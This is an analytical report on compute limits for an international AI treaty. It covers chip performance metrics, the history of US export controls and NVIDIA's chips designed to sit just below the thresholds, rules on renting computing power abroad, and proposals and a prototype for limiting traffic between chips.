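Nobody can get under the cap by switching to numbers with fewer bits. This makes sense if a 4-bit operation contributes nearly as much to training as a 16-bit one, as the NVFP4 experiment suggests.

But the draft's two limits count 4-bit operations inconsistently. The training limit counts them in full, while the hardware limit, which uses TPP, counts each one a quarter as much as a 16-bit operation. The hardware limit is supposed to make a banned run take two years on unmonitored chips. Four of NVIDIA's B300s have a combined TPP of 240,000 and 1,152 GB of memory, which keeps them below both of the draft's thresholds for a monitored cluster. Together they can reach 60 petaflops at 4 bits. At the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues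 assume, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 13 months and 10²³, the ceiling for further training of existing models, in 39 days.

One remedy would be to rate hardware by its raw speed in the fastest format suitable for training. A B300 would then count as 7.6 H100-equivalents instead of 3.8. Only two B300s would fit below the limit, and a banned run would again take slightly over two years. But someone would have to decide which formats are suitable and keep revising the list. A chip designed for 4-bit inference would also get a high score, even if nobody could train well on it.

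### Rated speed and achieved speed

All these figures are peak speeds. Real programs run slower because the arithmetic units often wait for data, and because some of the work isn't matrix multiplication.

Meta reported in 2024 that it had achieved 38% to 43% of the H100's 16-bit peak, or around 400 TFLOP/s per chip, when training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of these chips. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training of DeepSeek-V3, on a version of the H100 with equally fast arithmetic but slower links. Dividing the estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives about 310 TFLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek did most of its matrix arithmetic in 8 bits, so its utilisation was about 16% of the 8-bit peak. The same speed would be 32% of the 16-bit peak, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without the number format.

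The draft assumes 50% utilization at 8 bits, or 989 TFLOP/s per H100, which is well above what either company achieved. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at Meta's speed and about six at DeepSeek's. A small cluster should do somewhat better than a huge one, because fewer chips have to wait for each other. Even so, the two-year estimate seems to leave a fair margin for H100s, though 4-bit training on newer chips could reduce it.

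Better software can raise a chip's achieved speed long after it is sold. In 2024, programmers released FlashAttention-3, a new version of a routine for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. It raised the H100's utilisation during this step from about 35% to as much as 75%. Attention is only part of training, so the whole process speeds up by less, but an inspector who had tested the chip with the older software would have underestimated what it could do.

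Heat or a power limit can lower a chip's maximum speed by slowing its clock. If the H100's clock slows from 1.83 billion cycles per second to 1.4 billion, the chip can't exceed about 757 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, however good the software. Owners can set the H100's power limit as high as 700 watts. The H100 NVL runs on 350 to 400 watts and has 84% of the 700-watt H100's rated speed, so an operator who is short of electricity can save a lot of it by giving up a little speed.

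A change in a chip's electrical power limit doesn't affect its TPP unless the manufacturer also changes its rated speed. Lockwood notes that AMD's MI325X has the same rated speed as the older MI300X but a limit of 1,000 watts instead of 750. The extra power probably helps the MI325X stay near its top clock speed under a heavy load, but it doesn't raise the chip's TPP. The January 2026 export rule does, however, require applicants to report a chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP.

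### Which speed should a cap count?

Rated speed has large practical advantages. Anyone can look it up, and it doesn't depend on who runs the chip or how well they program. It is also an upper bound on achieved speed, which a regulator worried about future misuse needs. An owner could easily make achieved speed look low by running inefficient software during an inspection and installing better software afterwards.

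Manufacturers' claims need checking because a company that wants a high figure for marketing may want a low one once a threshold applies. The 2025 rule uses the highest value the manufacturer claims. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the specifications before export. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch and doesn't need to see any customer's models or data.

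The argument for counting achieved speed is that it determines how long training takes. Two chips with equal TPP may achieve very different speeds if one has mature software and the other doesn't. A cap on rated speed is therefore stricter than necessary on a party with poor software. It also gives that party a reason to improve its software, which would add capacity without using any of its allowance.

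However, a cap on achieved speed would require the parties to agree on a test program. Results would vary with the model, the number of chips and the programmers' skill, and every improvement in software would force the parties to reconsider how much hardware each side may keep. Engineers would also tune their chips to raise or lower their scores on the chosen test.

Rated speed is the better basis for a legal limit, but achieved speed is still useful for deciding how high to set it. The draft treaty follows roughly this approach, counting capacity by rated speed and using utilisation only to estimate how long a forbidden run would take. That estimate should assume high utilisation, because if it assumes 20% and a developer achieves 50%, the run would take less than half the expected time.

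Achieved speed matters more when inspectors want to know how much computing a monitored data centre has already done. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s could perform 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations at their full 8-bit speed. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform 1.0 × 10²⁴, which is the draft's ceiling. Inspectors couldn't determine from the ratings alone whether the operator had stayed close to the limit or exceeded it fivefold, so they would need records of the actual work.

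Scher and colleagues chose operations per second as their main measure because they consider it the most relevant property across different chip designs. They accept that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, are important in training, but think they matter less overall. They also say there is no precise line between AI chips and other processors, and using speed means they don't have to draw one. The draft requires monitoring of any set of chips that could be configured to train or run AI models and is fast enough in total, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

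## What have export rules measured, and how did chip makers respond?

US export controls are the longest-running test of legal limits on AI chips. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security has changed what it measures several times, often because NVIDIA had designed a chip to fall just below the previous limit. The first rules applied to each chip individually, but from January 2025 the bureau also tried to limit totals across chips.

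### October 2022: processing speed and link speed

The first limits came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

- its TPP, as the measure is now called, was at least 4,800;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory.

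ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that applications faced a "presumption of denial", which means that the bureau would normally refuse them.

Both thresholds were at or just below the specifications of NVIDIA's A100. NVIDIA responded with two products for China, the A800 and the H800.

| Chip | TPP (threshold 4,800) | NVLink speed (threshold 600 GB/s) | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
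| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | No |

The PCIe connection adds 64 GB per second to the A800's total and 128 to the H800's, which leaves both below 600.

The control applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so NVIDIA needed to get below only one. It slowed the links and did not reduce the processing speed. The rule also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the higher link speed, so a software setting that buyers could undo would not have been enough. NVIDIA said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

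The A800 was on sale about a month after the rule appeared, and the H800 followed in early 2023. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but the chip was still legal to sell. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million.

The interconnect condition had a sensible purpose. Many ordinary uses need only a few chips, so a limit on fast links might have restricted frontier training without affecting those uses. But that would work only if slow links seriously hampered training, and the bureau evidently decided within a year that they didn't hamper it enough.

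### October 2023: performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the interconnect condition. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around that condition. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as saying it made the change because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training.

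With the interconnect condition gone, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. That threshold alone would have created another loophole, because a manufacturer could have divided the H100's circuits among four small chips, each with a TPP of only 3,956, and a buyer could have matched one H100 by buying all four. According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, the bureau wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

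It did this with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4. Cutting the die into four divides both the TPP and the area by four, so each piece still has a density of 19.4. The A100's density is 6.0, and the bureau set its main density threshold just below that, at 5.92.

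| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification first |

For chips in the last two rows, an exporter could notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to allow the sale or require a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt unless their TPP reached 4,800, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

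NVIDIA again designed chips to fit. This time it had three for data centres.

| Chip | TPP | Die area | Performance density | How it stayed outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP below 2,400, density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 mm² | 5.2 | TPP below 1,600 |

The H20 fell 32 TPP points below its licensing limit, and the L2 fell 56 below. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 required a licence even though it was a gaming graphics card, because its TPP was about 5,280. The company therefore made the 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

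The H20 shows how the density limit worked. It uses the H100's full-size die with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Matching one H100's TPP takes 6.7 H20s, or about 5,440 square millimetres of silicon instead of 814. The rule let a Chinese company assemble any amount of processing speed but made it pay for a lot of idle silicon.

Small chips could still escape the rules altogether if their TPP was below 1,600. About ten L2s equal an H100 by TPP, but they are a poor substitute for training a large model because each has only 24 GB of ordinary graphics memory and no NVLink. The density limit becomes stricter over time without any amendment, because better manufacturing fits more transistors into the same area and the designer of a compliant chip has to waste more of them.

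A cap on total TPP does not need performance density. If a regulator adds up the TPP of every chip in a building, four chips that each have a quarter of an H100's TPP count the same as one H100. Performance density is only necessary because a per-chip limit does not depend on how many chips the buyer has.

Because the bureau had dropped the interconnect condition, NVIDIA could also give the H20 the H100's full interconnect speed of 900 GB per second. The H20 had 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second, more than the H100's 3,350, which made it a good chip for running finished models.

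### December 2024 and April 2025: memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security next introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes their purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own semiconductor industry. Chinese companies such as Huawei could design AI processors but relied on foreign suppliers for this memory.

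The rule again set a density limit, controlling stacks that delivered more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Each of the H100's stacks delivers 670 GB per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which works out to about 6 GB per second per square millimetre. Because the limit was relative to area, suppliers could not get around it by selling smaller stacks.

But the rule did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could still import an H20 with 96 GB of memory attached, though it could no longer import the stacks alone.

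The government closed that gap in April 2025 without publishing a new rule. It sent NVIDIA a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA disclosed the letter in a securities filing and said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and commitments.

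The letter to NVIDIA was private, but Intel told its own Chinese customers what the new thresholds were, as the Financial Times reported. A chip needed a licence if it reached any one of these:

- 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth;
- 1,100 GB per second of bandwidth to other devices;
- 1,700 GB per second for the two added together.

The H20's bandwidth to other devices was about 1,030 GB per second, which was under the limit, but its memory bandwidth was almost three times the limit. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second, according to Reuters. That was 2 GB per second below the limit. Few Chinese companies wanted the chip, and in September 2025 China's internet regulator told the largest of them to stop buying it.

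By then the US had begun to loosen its export controls. The administration had agreed in the summer to license the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell it the MI325X, for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

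The limits described so far applied to a chip's design. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much computing power each country could import. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off, and roughly 120 countries in the middle received allowances measured in aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips imported.

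| Allowance in the middle group | Aggregate TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027, under ordinary licences | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One specially approved company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Exporters also had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million aggregate TPP or more under the small-buyer allowance, according to JD Supra. That is about 200 H100s. The largest cloud companies could apply for a different limit, which let them place no more than 7% of their AI computing capacity in any one middle country.

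Because the allowances were set in TPP, they would not have loosened with each new generation of chips. The smallest allowance was the weak point, because purchases under it did not count towards the country's total. Buyers could have exploited this by setting up shell companies. A hundred separate buyers could together have imported 170,000 H100s a year, more than three times the country's three-year allocation.

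The Diffusion Rule's effectiveness was never tested. Industry and US allies objected to the rule, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later clarified that the decision did not help companies headquartered in China, because the licence requirement for them predated the rule. The bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

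### January 2026: two thresholds and a ratio

The rule that implemented the December announcement took effect on 15 January 2026. It kept the licence requirement for the H200, but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits, if the exporter met a list of conditions.

Case-by-case review is available only for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

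| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | About 29,000 | 3,700 GB/s | No |
| B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

Intel's Gaudi 3 has less memory bandwidth than an H200, and it would qualify if the rule's conditions were joined by "or" instead of "and".

The 2022 rule applied strict treatment only to chips that reached both of its thresholds, so NVIDIA could avoid strict treatment by weakening whichever property mattered less. The 2026 rule gives lenient treatment only to chips that are below both of its thresholds. A chip that reaches either one gets strict treatment, so NVIDIA would have to keep both properties low.

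The rule's 50% limit is measured in TPP. Paragraph (dd)(1)(iii) of the regulation compares the aggregate TPP exported to China with the aggregate TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The explanatory part of the document says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may be no more than half of the total "product shipped" to American customers, which sounds like a number of chips, but the explanation doesn't have legal force and the regulation does.

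Counting TPP instead of chips usually makes little difference in practice. The regulation compares sales of "the same advanced computing commodities", and every H200 has the same TPP, so half the TPP is half the chips. The difference would matter if an exporter could combine models, but the words "the same" appear to rule that out. Otherwise, one B200 sold in Texas, which has the TPP of about two and a half H200s, would allow the exporter to send more than one H200 to China.

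The count runs from the date the chip first went on sale in the United States to the date of the application. If American customers had bought a million H200s by then, half a million could go to China. Their combined TPP would be about 7.9 billion, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a middle-group country over three years. The 50% limit is therefore a ratio with no fixed ceiling, and a chip that has sold well in the United States for years already has a large allowance. Some exporters would also find it hard to prove compliance, because companies other than NVIDIA sell servers containing H200s and the rule does not specify how one of them would find out how much the others had shipped.

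The ratio does have one useful effect, whether or not the bureau intended it. A chip made only for China, as the A800 and H20 were, would have no American sales, so its export limit, set at half of those sales, would be zero. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Together, these conditions remove most of the reward for designing a chip to sit just below the thresholds.

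The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote its definition of memory bandwidth to make evasion difficult. The definition covers memory both inside and outside the package. If a designer moves memory further away and connects it through a link, that bandwidth must appear in either the memory figure or the interconnect figure. Exporters must report the interconnect figure, but it has no threshold. The H200 has the full 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth that the 2022 rule had kept out of China.

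The bureau said the change would protect American leadership in AI and that its conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. This economic argument has little to do with whether 21,000 is a safe threshold. The thresholds are just above the levels of the two chips that the president had already named.

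### November 2026: computing power for rent

None of these rules clearly covered a Chinese company that rented chips in another country. In the mid-2020s, data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew quickly to serve such customers. The US government had reason to be unsure whether it could regulate these rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the bureau that providing computing capacity is a service outside its regulations, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology.

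Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force three days later, set a limit on rented capacity. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The bureau's aim is to prevent those companies from training or running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. (The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" throughout, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.)

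National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The figures for the B200 and B300 are lower than those for the versions in NVIDIA's racks, which have TPPs of about 40,000 and 60,000. Three racks of 72 B300s have a total TPP of 11.7 million if each chip is counted at 54,000, which is below the threshold, but 13.0 million at 60,000, which exceeds it.

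A cluster at the threshold is small by commercial standards but could still be dangerous. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about 116 days to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, a threshold 47 times lower. The new limit is still much stricter than the bureau's May 2025 guidance, in which it told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run thousands of H100s.

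### When several data centres count as one

An operator could try to stay below 12 million by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule includes "digitally-linked infrastructure", so the link does not have to be a dedicated cable.

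Suppose one operator has three sites and rents 300 H100s at each to a Chinese company. Each site provides 4.7 million aggregate TPP, which is below the threshold if the sites run independently. But if the operator's software moves jobs between them, they count together as 14.2 million and the supplier needs a licence.

The test depends on how the operator runs its sites, so it is less clear how it applies when a customer combines chips from several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each provider would be below the threshold, at 11.1 million, and the company would have 7,000 H100s. If the company trained one model on all of them, whether they counted as linked would depend on how the bureau interprets "digitally-linked".

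Lawyers' summaries also leave unclear whether the bureau counts each company's computing power separately or adds it together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies" from the restricted countries, while Katten refers to "a" company. If ten Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s at one site, no single company would exceed the threshold of 12 million, but together they would have 79 million. The bureau invited comments on the rule for 60 days, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up as points worth raising.

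The document also reinterprets a control from 2023, which requires a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now says that this phrase has always covered a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. So there are two tests, one absolute and one relative:

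- A site with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company provides only 9.5 million aggregate TPP, but the company uses 60% of the site, so the older control applies.
- A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 2,000 to the same company gives it only 2% of the capacity, but that is 31.6 million aggregate TPP, so the new control applies.

The relative test may have surprised companies that relied on the bureau's earlier advice, especially as the bureau suggests that violators report themselves.

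### Gaps and enforcement

The November rule's effect depends largely on enforcement. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use for frontier training, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In its model, each additional tenth of this rented capacity that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative.

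The most disputed gap is an exemption for data-centre capacity used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The bureau says that these systems don't pose the same security threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and their TPP is the same either way. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption "could become a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which operates two of the largest sites in Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

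Data centres in the United States are another gap. The National Law Review points out that the rule does not apply to chips installed there, because they have never been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent them. ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with this. It is more worried about intermediaries that hide the real customer, and about whether the Commerce Department wants to enforce a rule that others directed. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

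### Omitted metrics, and what a treaty would face

NVIDIA's products for China suggest that when a per-chip limit covers only some features, engineers focus on the others. NVIDIA slowed the links on the A800 and H800 but kept their arithmetic speed. After the bureau stopped counting link speed and lowered the permitted arithmetic speed, NVIDIA offered the H20, which had fast links and more memory bandwidth than the H100. After the bureau began counting memory bandwidth, NVIDIA offered the RTX Pro 6000D, whose memory bandwidth was two gigabytes per second below the limit.

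If a chip must reach every threshold before a rule applies, adding a threshold weakens the rule, because a designer can avoid it by keeping the chip below any one of them. NVIDIA avoided the 2022 rule by staying below its interconnect threshold. Had the bureau added a memory threshold on the same terms, the rule would have been weaker still. An extra measure helps only if reaching it is enough to trigger the control, as in April 2025.

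The bureau acted against the A800 only after it had been on sale for about eleven months, and against the H20 only after more than a year. Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought in the meantime, because export controls don't apply to hardware that has already arrived. The United States could amend its rules alone, but under a treaty the other parties would have to agree to each correction, including any party that benefited from the loophole.

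In other ways, the comparison makes treaties look worse than they should. NVIDIA earned a great deal by selling the best chip the export rules allowed, and the sharp line between legal and illegal products made the last few points of TPP very valuable. A cap on total TPP has no such line for individual chips, so a slightly faster chip uses slightly more of the allowance. Properties the cap leaves out would still matter, because a country near its limit would want chips with the most memory and the fastest links for each point of TPP. But the advantage would build up gradually, and inspectors could see which chips the country was buying.

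The rule changes also don't reliably show which measures failed. The bureau replaced the interconnect condition because chips below the limits were still useful for training, but it raised the acceptable TPP to 21,000 because the president had decided to allow two particular products. Smuggling also makes it harder to judge a metric by how much computing power China ended up with.

There is much less evidence about limits on totals, which a treaty would most likely use, than about limits on single chips. The government abandoned the Diffusion Rule before any country reached its allocation. The 50% ratio has no fixed ceiling, and the 12-million threshold took effect only in November 2026. Neither limits what a country makes for itself. A treaty would have to, but the United States cannot test such a limit with export rules.

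## Should a cap count the links between chips?

The United States stopped counting link speed in its export rules in 2023, because chips with slower links were still useful for training. But those links were not very slow. NVIDIA's H800 could exchange 400 GB per second with other chips, while some proposals for AI agreements would limit the traffic leaving a whole group of chips to 1 MB per second or less. Whether such a low limit would stop training depends on what the chips have to send each other.

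### What travels between chips

A developer can divide a training run among chips in several ways, and each sends different data over the links. The table shows how much data each method sends for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 16-bit numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this model to work out a limit on links, and the amounts in the table follow from its figures.

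| What travels | Why chips send it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (proposed adjustments to the parameters) | Copies of the model that train on different examples must combine their adjustments | 810 GB each way per training step |
| Parameters | Chips that each store part of the model borrow the rest when they need it | Up to 810 GB per pass through the model |
| Activations (intermediate results) | Chips that each run some of the layers pass their results on | 33 KB per token at each handover |
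| Tokens | Users send prompts and receive answers | About 2 bytes per token |

In ordinary training, every copy of a model has to exchange gradients with the others after each step. Inference produces no gradients, and each copy of a finished model answers its own users, so the copies don't need to exchange data with each other. Only prompts and answers need to enter or leave each copy.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. The model's gradients take up 1.34 TB. If a copy of the model sends and receives that much every 10 seconds, its links carry about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which the paper rounds to 10¹¹. For inference, they assume a rack of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token,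 which comes to 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶.

Scher and Thiergart had found an even larger ratio, 1.5 million, based on 131 GB per second in training and 85 KB per second in inference. Much of the disagreement comes from their assumption that each GPU would serve users only about 310 tokens per second. Inference traffic grows as chips and software improve, so a fixed limit on it would eventually obstruct legitimate work.

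### How fast links turn many chips into one system

The low inference figures apply only to traffic in and out of a complete copy of the model. If a copy is spread over many chips, the traffic among those chips can be very heavy. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts. In most layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. When those experts are on different chips, the token's activations have to travel to those chips and back in each of these layers. DeepSeek spreads one copy of the model over 144 H800s while it writes answers.

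Huawei built its CloudMatrix 384 for this kind of work. The system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and that the extra delay is under a millionth of a second. Software can therefore treat the 384 chips almost as one very large server. In DeepSeek's H800 clusters, by comparison, one-way bandwidth falls from 200 GB per second within a server to 50 GB per second on a link between servers.

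The individual chips are weaker than NVIDIA's. Zuo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply about 1,500 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, or a TPP of roughly 12,000. *StrataCL* (2026) reports that each of a chip's two dies has 64 GB of memory.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA rack of 72 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| TPP of each chip | About 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | About 290 | About 180 |
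| Total high-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | 13.8 TB |

Huawei made up for slow chips by using more of them and paying for a network to join them into one system. In Huawei's own tests, this system served DeepSeek-R1 at a higher rate per unit of rated speed than the H100 and H800 did in published results. The tests covered only inference, although Huawei designed the system for training too.

Without fast links between them, the 384 chips would have the same aggregate TPP but would be far less useful for one large job. That is a reason to take links into account, but not necessarily to put them in the formula for capacity. A regulator could score well-connected chips higher, but the right bonus would depend on the program being run, and the parties would have to renegotiate it whenever developers changed how they divide work among chips.

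### Using links to group chips or to restrict them

A cap can use link speed to decide which chips inspectors should add together, without slowing anything down. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, treats servers as one cluster if the total bandwidth between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second. The phrase "linked data centers" in the November 2026 US rule has a similar purpose.

Alternatively, an agreement could limit the links themselves, so that chips can run a model but cannot efficiently train a large one. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a small number of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to connect to more chips. The manufacturer would build in the restriction. Scher and Thiergart would put it in the network equipment instead, which would also work for chips already in use but would require inspections and cameras inside the data centre.

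One proposal is to group chips into "pods" of 128 H100s, because Meta ran each copy of Llama 3.1 405B on that many chips for most of its training. Within a pod, chips could communicate at full speed. Traffic into and out of the pod would stay below 1 megabit (125 KB) per second in each direction, just above the estimated 85 KB per second for inference. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing the operator's code, data or model.

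Smaller pods could also restrict inference. Even eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory, have too little for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, so an operator with pods of four could credibly claim not to be running models of that size. The restriction would also be easy to reverse, which would help the parties if they later agreed to allow a training run, but would also help a party that decided to leave the agreement.

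In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the company Lucid Computing proposes a looser limit for a rack of 72 GPUs. The limit allows for racks that process many images, which the company estimates could need 30 to 60 MB per second. The proposals differ greatly, even after adjusting for the size of each group of chips.

| Proposal | Group of chips | Limit on outside traffic | Limit per chip |
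|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 0.125 MB/s | 0.001 MB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | 0.5 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 B200s | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |

### MIRI's prototype

The 1 MB figure comes from a test that Sarbakysh and Moskvin published in July 2026. Aaron Scher, first author on MIRI's draft treaty, supervised the project. The pair rented two servers, or nodes, each with two 80 GB A100s, and connected them with a 100-gigabit Ethernet line. A small program on each node recorded network traffic every 15 seconds, and they mostly looked at five-minute averages.

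They ran two kinds of ordinary training and three kinds of inference.

| Work | Model | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B | 2–3 GB/s |
| Further training | A Mixtral mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters | 2–3 GB/s |
| Writing text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | Wan2.2 | Under 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

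The video result was somewhat surprising, because Scher and Thiergart had worried that images and video might need too much bandwidth. Videos are large files, but chips take so long to generate them that average traffic stays low.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB per second would keep a banned run from finishing in a reasonable time. One of their ordinary training runs moved more than 10 TB between the nodes. Moving that much data takes about an hour and a half at 2 GB per second and almost four months at 1 MB per second.

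Permitted work broke the limit when a node loaded a model's parameters over the network, which it has to do before serving the model unless the parameters are stored locally. This pushed traffic well above 1 MB per second. At 1 MB per second, a 140 GB model would take 39 hours to load. Under Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. An agreement would therefore need an exception, such as a switch that allows full speed once every 48 hours, or a server that inspectors trust to check a model before passing it on.

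The prototype's thresholds are given in different units. The proposed procedure starts from a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second, while the hard limit recommended in the results is 1 megabyte per second. A megabyte is eight megabits, so the recommended limit is within the default range. Sending 2 GB within an hour, an average of 4.4 megabits per second, also sets off an alert. A node could therefore obey the hard limit and still set off the alert, as image generation at a constant 700 KB per second would after 48 minutes.

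This is useful evidence that the mechanism can work on real hardware, but we can learn little about large data centres from the size of the gap between training and inference. The text model ran on a single node, so hardly anything except prompts and answers could have passed between the two nodes. The load was also light, at one request every two seconds in the comparison of text and images. If a rack of 72 GPUs generated images at the same rate per GPU as the prototype's four, its traffic could peak at 12.6 MB per second. Even for text, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB per second for a 72-GPU rack, which is over their limit.

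They acknowledge most of this. They describe the thresholds as specific to their models and cluster, and their procedure lets an operator negotiate a higher limit. They also call the monitor "trivially spoofable", because it is software running on the inspected party's machines. It covered only the main network connection and the links inside each node. They did not test the experiments that use much of a real laboratory's computing power, or common techniques such as storing context between requests.

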